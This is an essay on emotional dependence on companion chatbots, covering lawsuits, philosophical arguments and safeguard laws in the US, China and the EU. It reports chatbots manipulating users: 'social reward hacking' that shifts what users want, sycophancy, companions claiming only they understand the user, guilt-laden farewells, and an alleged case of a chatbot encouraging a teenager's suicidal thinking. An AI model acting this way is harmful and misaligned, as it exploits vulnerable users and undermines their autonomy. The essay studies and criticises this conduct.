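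Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and that it became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and encouraged his suicidal thinking. They also allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o in ways that foster psychological dependence. His father, Matthew Raine, described ChatGPT's change from homework helper to confidant at a US Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2025, where Garcia also testified.

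OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit. The company said he had shown signs of serious risk long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. No court had ruled on the family's claims by then. Scientific American reports that several AI companies face legal action over teenagers' use of their chatbots.

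Cases like these can show how a chatbot responded to someone in danger, and perhaps that its safeguards failed, but not how often chatbots contribute to a death. If 600 teenagers in a country die by suicide in a year and 64% of all its teenagers use chatbots, about 384 of those who died would have been users even if chatbots had no effect, and some would have confided in a chatbot about their distress. Any deaths that chatbots prevented would not appear in lawsuits.

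Lawsuits could also understate the harm, because many families never see the conversations or don't go to court. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to compare deaths or serious self-harm among teenagers who depended on a chatbot with those among similar teenagers who didn't but were equally depressed beforehand. These events are rare, so the study would need very many participants and probably access to the companies' records.

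## Whether depending on a chatbot is bad in itself

Most worries about dependence concern its effects, such as loneliness or less patience with friends, but some dependent people may suffer none of these. Weber-Guskar (2021), in *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?*, describes a man she calls Cheng, whose story she takes from a media report. He has a job, gets on with his colleagues and sees friends in his spare time. At home he has Azuma, a hologram that asks how he slept and sends him messages during the day. When Azuma breaks down for a few days, he gets very nervous and can't wait to have it back.

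Suppose Cheng also can't calm down after a bad day without Azuma and would struggle to cut back. He is then fully dependent, but suppose he is as happy and sociable as ever. His dependence might still be bad for him, or the company that sells Azuma might have wronged him. These are separate questions, since a thief wrongs someone even if the victim never misses the money.

### The argument from reciprocity

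1. Close relationships are valuable partly because the other person can need us, refuse us and be hurt by us.
2. A chatbot can do none of these things.
3. So a relationship with a chatbot lacks part of the value of a close relationship.

The ability to refuse matters in a friendship because a friend who could have spent the evening elsewhere has chosen to spend it with you. Weijers (2025) points out in *Captive friends* that most AI companions can't end the relationship. Some tell users "I need you", but the app isn't deprived of anything when the user leaves.

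The philosopher John Danaher rejects the second premise. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, he argues that robots can be our friends even in the demanding sense that goes back to Aristotle. We can't see into our human friends' minds either, so we judge them by their behaviour, and a robot can behave the same way. Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, replies that behaviour is only evidence of friendship. In her example, Ala acts as a friend to Pia, but only because Pia's popularity helps his own status. If Pia found out, she would surely feel that he had never been her friend, however well he had treated her. Kind behaviour is good evidence that a person cares, since people who don't care usually show it eventually, but it is much weaker evidence in a chatbot that developers have trained to sound caring.

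A future companion might really care about its user. VandenHombergh (2026), in *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship*, argues that befriending it would then be wrong for a different reason. He imagines a version of *Romeo and Juliet* in which Juliet's family raises her from infancy to love Romeo and nobody else. Romeo learns of this and proposes anyway. VandenHombergh argues that Romeo takes unfair advantage of Juliet, and that people who befriended a companion built to want their friendship would do the same to it. The victim would be the companion rather than the user, but the example also shows that reciprocity would require a companion to be free to prefer someone else, as well as able to feel.

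The best objection to the argument from reciprocity is that people get comfort from diaries, pets, prayer and fiction without full reciprocity. Weber-Guskar adds that parents love infants who can't return the same feelings. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) notes that Epicurean and Confucian ethics both value unequal relationships, such as those between mentor and student or parent and child. The comparisons with infants, pets and prayer are weaker than they look, because infants and pets need care and can be hurt, and people who pray generally believe that someone hears them. Diaries and novels are closer to chatbots, and they show that comfort doesn't require reciprocity. But comfort may not be all we want from the people close to us, and Weber-Guskar herself accepts that some goods depend on mutual feeling, such as being understood by someone who has felt something similar.

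The argument therefore shows that Cheng's relationship with Azuma lacks something valuable, but that doesn't make it bad. A walk alone lacks conversation, and there is nothing wrong with it. A critic could still say that Cheng wastes affection on a machine when people need it. Weber-Guskar answers that nobody has a right to his affection, so he neglects no duty by giving some of it to Azuma. That seems a good enough answer for someone who sees his friends as much as before.

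### The argument from autonomy

1. A system should not shape people's preferences when its owner profits from the change.
2. Companion chatbots make people want to spend more time with them, and the companies that run them profit from this.
3. So companion chatbots should not shape people's preferences in this way.

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals, and researchers have usually treated those goals as fixed. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that this assumption fails once someone has a continuing relationship with an AI, because the relationship changes what the person wants and how they judge what they get. Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the person and the AI influence each other.

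The main danger they describe is "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, an AI uses social cues to change what its user wants or believes, and gains longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it. A possible example appears in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, where the legal scholar Claire Boine says that two minutes after she downloaded Replika, it wrote that it missed her and offered to send a selfie.

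Kirk and colleagues treat autonomy, the ability to make choices that are authentically one's own, as a basic psychological need. On that view, social reward hacking could leave Cheng worse off even though he is no less happy.

One objection to the argument from autonomy is that friends, advertisers and therapists shape preferences too. A friend may turn someone into a football fan, and a therapist earns money from sessions that a client has come to value. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by giving people the confidence to act for themselves, but AI companions are a more ambiguous case. Anyone who makes the argument must therefore explain which influences are illegitimate, and Kirk and colleagues admit that this is hard.

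Forbidding all influence wouldn't work. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) discusses a rule under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might have. This rule would often prevent the AI from acting.

Another test is whether people can understand why they have a preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) attributes this test to the philosopher Ben Colburn, who uses it to explain what is wrong with subliminal influence. The test is too lenient for chatbots, because Cheng could read a full account of how Azuma's makers trained it and still feel guilty whenever he switched it off. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works.

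A third test is whether the person would approve of the change on reflection. Kanwal and Tran write a version of it in symbols. Let τ stand for everything that happens and θ_T for the preferences the person has at the end. The AI passes if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how strongly the person, looking back, would prefer that things had gone differently, and ε is the most dissatisfaction we are willing to tolerate. The trouble is that an AI can pass by changing θ_T. If Azuma gradually taught Cheng to want only company that never argued with him, he would look back with no regrets. Using his original preferences instead would create the opposite problem, since a heavy drinker who learns to value sobriety in therapy might fail the test. Kanwal and Tran add other requirements, including limits on manipulation and on conflict between a person's short-term wants and lasting values.

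It is probably better to ask how the influence works. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging influence, treats influence as acceptable unless a specific property makes it wrongful. Persuading someone with good reasons is the standard example of acceptable influence. If a companion chatbot gives a lonely man good reasons to phone his brother, it does him no wrong, even if he renews his subscription out of gratitude. But some of the companions that Chen and Hiniker studied claimed that only they truly understood the user, and that family or friends didn't deserve the user's confidences. It would be wrong for a friend to say this too. Profit matters because it gives a company a reason to leave such behaviour in place.

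So the argument from autonomy can show that a company has wronged its users by how it made them dependent, but not that every dependent user has been wronged.

### The argument from deception

1. An emotional bond with a chatbot rests on the belief that it cares.
2. The chatbot doesn't care.
3. So either the company has deceived its users or they have deceived themselves.
4. Deception of this kind is wrong.

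Many users don't believe their chatbot is a person. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks heard from dozens of grieving users. She told Scientific American that they knew the chatbot wasn't a person but felt something like "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". Weber-Guskar compares this to reading a novel, in which characters move us even though we know they are invented.

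She also sees a problem with the comparison. A reader closes the book and goes back to ordinary life, and Anna Karenina does the same thing whatever the reader says. Azuma answers Cheng and is part of his day for years, so it may be hard to tell his imaginative play from self-deception. The British trial gives this doubt some support, since a month with a friendlier chatbot made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, and so people who know at the start what they are talking to may become less sure.

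In a thesis on friendship with robots, Hornsby argues that users who believe a robot is their friend are deluded, while those who only make believe are playing a game. Nobody knows how many people fall into each group. According to Serwis Naukowy UW, the University of Warsaw's science site, the philosopher Emilia Kaczmarek says even self-deception may be harmless. Hornsby's argument therefore applies to some users at most.

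A stronger version concerns what users can count on. When one young woman in Chen and Hiniker's study worried that she might still be single at college, her chatbot companion told her it was always there for her. She could know it was a program and still rely on that promise, but the company could change or close the service at any time. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) argues that it is wrong to encourage the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping this power, unless weightier reasons justify it.

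Lange compares the company to a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust. A contract clause denying any special duty to the client wouldn't cancel what the adviser owes her. He also uses the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls for words that Cyrano writes for Christian. Even if she knew this, she couldn't hold Christian to promises he hadn't written, and she isn't in a relationship with Cyrano. Likewise, a user who complains to a companion chatbot that has been changed is not talking to whoever changed it.

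Lange thinks that users form these expectations regardless of what they know about the technology. That is partly an empirical claim, and it can't be true of everyone. Someone who fully accepts that the app may be gone next year has little expectation that could be disappointed. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that many other people expect a chatbot to last.

### A companion that nobody can withdraw or alter

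Suppose that Azuma runs on a computer in Cheng's flat, never breaks, and can't be changed or shut down by any company. Lange accepts that his objection would not apply to a companion under the user's own control. Cheng can't alter Azuma in this case, but no outsider can either, and "I'll always be here" is now true. The company would also earn nothing more by keeping Cheng attached, although it may have trained Azuma to be clingy before selling it.

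Cheng will never suffer from an outage, so his dependence looks more like needing glasses, which few people think is bad in itself. This suggests that much of what is bad about depending on a chatbot comes from the risk of losing it. But Azuma, unlike glasses, can affect what Cheng wants.

Permanence does not weaken the argument from reciprocity, since a companion that can never leave is even less able to refuse Cheng. It would also prevent anyone from correcting Azuma if it flattered him. OpenAI could withdraw its overly flattering update to GPT-4o because it had the power to change the model.

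### Two users, one with friends

Suppose two women are equally attached to the same chatbot and get equal comfort from it, but only one has friends to turn to. Most people would worry more about the one without friends. If so, the worry can't be only about attachment, which is the same in both.

The woman without friends has no other source of reciprocity. She also has nobody to tell her when the companion's advice is bad, which gives the company more power over her. Lange cites the philosopher Robert Goodin's view that those who benefit from someone's vulnerability have special duties towards that person. If Goodin is right, the company should be more careful with her.

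She shouldn't necessarily give the companion up, because she would still have no friends and would lose the comfort as well. TechRadar's *Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful* makes this point about proposals to restrict AI companions, arguing that taking the AI away "only exposes the gap underneath". The psychologist Rose Guingrich told Scientific American that researchers should ask what alternatives heavy users have and how easily they can reach them. The woman without friends therefore has less reason to stop using the chatbot until she finds human company, even though she needs that company more.

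### The case against paternalism

Opponents of paternalism think that adults are entitled to make these decisions for themselves, even badly. *The case for treating adults as adults*, from the American free speech organisation FIRE, says that "Adulthood presumes the capacity for judgment, including the freedom to err." FIRE argues that the user decides what to ask a chatbot and what to do with the answer, and that requiring companies to remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable users would treat every adult as if on suicide watch. It also points to earlier panics over radio drama, comic books and television. Weber-Guskar argues that a rule about how people should spend their affection would violate their autonomy in an important part of life.

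This is a strong reply to anyone who would take Azuma away from Cheng for his own good. A critic might answer that Cheng wants Azuma only because Azuma has shaped his wants, but would need evidence of manipulation beyond Cheng's wish to continue. If attachment alone discredited his judgement, no attached user could ever show that they had chosen freely.

It is a weaker defence of companies, because a rule against making users feel guilty for leaving restricts the company's conduct and leaves users free to choose. In *AI Companions and Family Law*, the legal scholar Clare Huntington points out that the law already intervenes in families when unequal power makes a relationship harmful, and argues that it should do the same between technology companies and users of AI companions. FIRE would object that a chatbot's words are protected speech and that penalising their emotional effects invites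 the government to police ideas. This objection is a reason to write such rules narrowly, but it doesn't make the manipulation acceptable.

These objections refute the claim that dependence on a chatbot is always bad in itself, but they don't refute two narrower conclusions. People have reason to want relationships that a chatbot can't provide, and a company can wrong even a contented user by manipulating them or by encouraging them to rely on something it may take away.

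Difficulty limiting use can also be bad for a happy person, though it isn't always. Most parents couldn't stop caring about their children if they tried, and we don't regard that as a defect, because they wouldn't want to stop. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al.), Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, similarly treats reliance on AI as acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". An AI can influence that reflection, so a person's approval isn't conclusive, and their disapproval is stronger evidence. If Cheng decided he wanted his evenings back and found he couldn't switch Azuma off, his dependence would be bad by his own standards, even if he was cheerful the rest of the time.

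## Safeguards by companies and lawmakers

Companies and lawmakers designed many of their safeguards for users in immediate danger, particularly after the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. A referral to a crisis hotline may save someone's life, but it doesn't help a person who isn't suicidal but can't get through an evening without a chatbot. Other safeguards address dependence, though researchers have tested very few of them.

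### Changing what the chatbot writes

In the October 2025 post where it estimated how many users were over-attached to ChatGPT, OpenAI announced that it would test future models for emotional reliance before release. It had already run such a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations. An automated grader judged that the updated GPT-5 replied as OpenAI wanted in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the previous version. For example, if a user writes that they would rather talk to ChatGPT than to people, OpenAI wants a friendly reply that still encourages them to value the people in their life.

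This measure is aimed directly at dependence, but the test covers only the chatbot's replies. A user could read a kind sentence about friends every night and remain just as dependent. OpenAI could give the new replies to a random half of users and compare the two halves some months later to see whether the replies reduce dependence. Companies already run experiments like this to see which version users like.

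Training chatbots not to flatter has better evidence, since Claude became less sycophantic about relationships after Anthropic trained it to be. Such training should help people who have come to expect approval. It may do less to reduce dependence, because someone can still rely on an honest chatbot every night.

OpenAI has also let ChatGPT users choose among preset personalities and adjust the chatbot's warmth, which is useful for people who find the default style cloying. But this is a weak safeguard, because about half of people choose the flattering chatbot when they can compare several, and those who most want reassurance may be the least likely to turn the warmth down.

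### Notices and crisis plans in California and New York

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. It also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. Under the law's text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), operators must:

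- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services
- warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors
- tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours of continuing use to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
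- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Of these measures, only the break reminder concerns dependence, and the annual reports will not cover how many users are dependent.

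New York's first law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Unlike California's three-hour reminder, New York's also applies to adults. Users can't sue under the law, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

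Whether these laws cover ChatGPT may depend on one word in each law's exemption. California exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as productivity. That exemption probably doesn't apply to ChatGPT, because many people also use it for comfort. New York exempts systems used "primarily" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. OpenAI could plausibly argue that this describes ChatGPT.

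### Whether reminders help

A reminder every three hours will miss most dependent users. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour after waking, an hour at lunch and two hours before bed spends four hours a day without triggering the reminder. It would also miss a woman who needs a chatbot for twenty minutes after each quarrel with her partner. OpenAI added break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, but users can dismiss them and continue.

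Notices that a chatbot isn't human are meant for users who have forgotten or never knew, but many attached users already know. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, believing that AI had written a flattering reply didn't protect people from its influence.

A notice could still affect how the conversation feels. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that AI-written replies can make people feel heard, but less so when the replies are labelled as AI. If people return because they feel heard, a label might slow the growth of dependence. It would also take away some of the comfort, which matters more to a housebound person with nobody else to talk to than to a student with many friends.

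Some people choose AI because they expect less judgement from it than from a person. A notice reminding them that they are not talking to a human might even encourage them to confide in the chatbot.

None of these studies tested a notice that reappears every few hours for months, which is what the laws require. Researchers could easily run a trial that gives some users of the same chatbot regular notices, others break reminders and the rest neither. They could then measure users' distress during a planned outage and how well users kept to a limit they had set themselves.

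Limiting a chatbot's notifications may be a better safeguard than showing users notices about the chatbot. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*, M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yun examined the interfaces of eight popular chatbots and recommended letting users switch off messages that chatbots send to start conversations. They argued that such messages can feel like a sign that the chatbot cares, and compared the unpredictability of its replies to that of a slot machine. They drew the claims about addiction from earlier research and did not measure users' reactions. But an off switch barely inconveniences users, so it can be justified on weaker evidence than a ban.

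### Keeping minors away from companions

Character.AI went much further than reminders. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November, with a daily limit of two hours in the meantime. It also introduced age checks. Removing open-ended chat prevents dependence on Character.AI among the minors the company identifies, but some may have moved to another chatbot, and those already dependent had less than a month to prepare. Because the company removed the feature for all minors at once, researchers could not compare them with similar young users who kept it.

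According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, ChatGPT users whom OpenAI judges likely to be under 18 may get a version with less romantic roleplay and graphic content. If a teenager is in acute distress, OpenAI may notify a linked parent or, in rare cases, the police. The limits on romantic roleplay could reduce attachment. The notifications are for emergencies, but they could also lead a teenager who is afraid of their parents to stop mentioning how bad things are.

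Age checks misclassify some minors as adults and some adults as minors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and a system correctly identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, and miss 10 minors. A third of the restricted users would be adults, who would have to prove their age to regain full access.

New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, restricts much of what makes a chatbot seem like a friend. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve features that operators may not provide to minors. These include:

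- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions
- implying a personal relationship with the user
- expressing personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
- encouraging secrecy or self-isolation.

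The law covers any generative AI, including general-purpose chatbots, that has a natural language interface and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Tools for customer service, research or technical assistance are exempt only if they can't discuss other topics. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

The law will also affect adults, because an operator may provide these features only after using an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor. An adult's word isn't enough. A 40-year-old in Buffalo may have to pass an age check before a chatbot can refer to what she told it yesterday. To limit the loss of privacy, the law requires operators to delete age data immediately after the check and to offer at least one method that preserves anonymity or doesn't use government identification.

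*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Jim Steyer of the watchdog group Common Sense Media calls the state's new law the strongest children's AI safety law in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, so it isn't clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old her essay is good might be flattering her or assessing it accurately. The law may also conflict with an earlier New York law that requires chatbots to look out for suicidal thoughts. If a boy writes that he no longer sees the point of anything, the most useful reply may be an unprompted question about his feelings, which the new law might prohibit.

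Business groups object that the law would deprive minors of useful tools. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version, the Business Council of New York State argued that the definition covered tutoring software, language-learning apps and accessibility tools. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes the council's claim that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential technology. This seems exaggerated, since tutoring software can teach maths without professing feelings. The memory rule is a more serious problem for such software, at least if "matters personal to the user" includes a pupil's trouble with fractions the week before.

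California also passed new laws in September 2026. They will require chatbot developers to assess the risks to children every year, publish the results and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) adds that the package limits chatbot sessions. Laws taking effect in Washington and Oregon on 1 January 2027 prohibit specific manipulative tactics with minors, such as simulated abandonment, according to Just Security. Simulated abandonment resembles the guilt-inducing farewells of companion apps, but these laws don't protect adults from such tactics.

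### China's rules on emotional dependence

China directly regulates emotional dependence on AI for both adults and children. Its measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, question-answering tools and educational services are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

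The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation gives the full text of the provisions. Article 8 prohibits pandering to users so much that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal to replace social contact or foster dependence. Article 18 requires providers to tell users prominently that the content comes from AI if they show signs of excessive dependence, and to give a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. The time reminder applies to all users, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties towards dependent ones.

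Under Article 19, a provider must stop promptly when a user asks to leave and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. This would apply even if the model had learned in training to give replies that discourage users from leaving. Providers also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14.

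Serious violations carry fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if they harm someone's life or health. These fines are tiny for large companies, so the power to shut down a service matters far more. Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launching a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Just Security points out that emotional dependence isn't a separate category in this assessment, so regulators may have to infer it from signs such as how long people use the service.

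The early effects show that a rule against dependence can hurt people who are already dependent. Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, closed their user-made characters around the day the measures took effect, with about ten days' notice. Some users lost characters modelled on dead relatives, and others lost companions they had talked to every day for two years. Smaller apps kept running, and Doubao's owner, ByteDance, directed users to its companion app Maoxiang, so some of the attachment has probably moved to other apps. A gradual withdrawal would have been kinder. The measures require notice before a service closes but set no minimum period.

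### Federal, European and social media cases

The United States has no comparable federal rule. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of companion chatbots, but nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, Just Security reports. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Levy.

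The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban protects adults too, but the average effects in most trials are so small that a regulator would struggle to prove significant harm without evidence about particular users.

Legal action over feeds is further along. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. The case focused on design features such as endless scrolling because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The verdict is poor evidence of how often such features cause harm, since the jury considered one person's history.

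In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It also found TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective, partly because users can easily dismiss them. Break reminders on chatbots are equally easy to dismiss. TikTok can respond to the preliminary finding before the Commission decides.

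California's new ban on addictive features for users under 16 takes a similar approach. It is unlikely to improve mood much, since hiding like counts or paying people to quit Instagram had little effect in studies. But those studies mostly involved adults, and helping teenagers stop using an app when they want to is worthwhile even if it doesn't make them happier.

### The proposals by Shi and colleagues

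Shi and colleagues argue that laws like SB 243 protect too few people and look at individual conversations when they should look at how a person's habits change over months.

Their first proposal is to make clear that the rules cover general-purpose chatbots. Good evidence supports this, since most people who seek comfort from AI use these chatbots. The burden depends on what the rules require. A crisis protocol would be a small burden for a coding assistant, but New York's twelve prohibitions could change nearly every answer it gives a teenager.

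They also want chatbots to warn new users that AI may change whom they turn to for support, and to notify them when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. Neither notice has been tested in a trial. The second could irritate or hurt users, since someone who has just mentioned a miscarriage while drafting an email to her manager may not want a pop-up about it. This notice would also require the company to monitor every conversation for signs of emotion.

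Following people over time raises a larger privacy problem, because it requires a record of when someone was upset and how often they came back. A company could reduce the risk by keeping only weekly totals on the user's device. The user could then see that their emotional conversations had gone from one a week to ten, and the company would not know what any of them were about.

The proposal to separate emotional support from engagement targets addresses a likely cause of dependence, since engagement and attachment peaked together in the British trial. But dropping time spent and return visits as targets wouldn't remove flattery, which has other sources in training. Regulators would also need access to training records to check compliance. The proposal protects free expression better than New York's list does, because it restricts what a company optimises without restricting the opinions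 a chatbot can express.

Shi and colleagues also propose that chatbots periodically encourage users to take the problem they are discussing to a friend, relative or professional. The experiment in which people used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation gives this some indirect support. Helping a user work out what to say to a sister may work better than a general suggestion to call her.

The weakest proposal is a cap on memory between emotional conversations, which Shi and colleagues argue for but did not test. Memory made little difference in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. It could matter more over a year, but a cap would make users explain a bereavement again every time, and a chatbot might not detect that someone who mentioned self-harm on Monday sounds worse on Thursday. Letting users see, edit and delete what a chatbot stores about them would protect their privacy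 with fewer drawbacks.

Finally, they propose independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is correlated with loneliness and less human contact. Like the surveys, these audits could not show that chatbot use causes loneliness, since lonely people seek out chatbots. Regulators would learn more if they required companies to introduce new features, such as longer memory or a warmer default tone, to randomly chosen adults first and to publish how those adults' dependence and social contact changed over the following six months.
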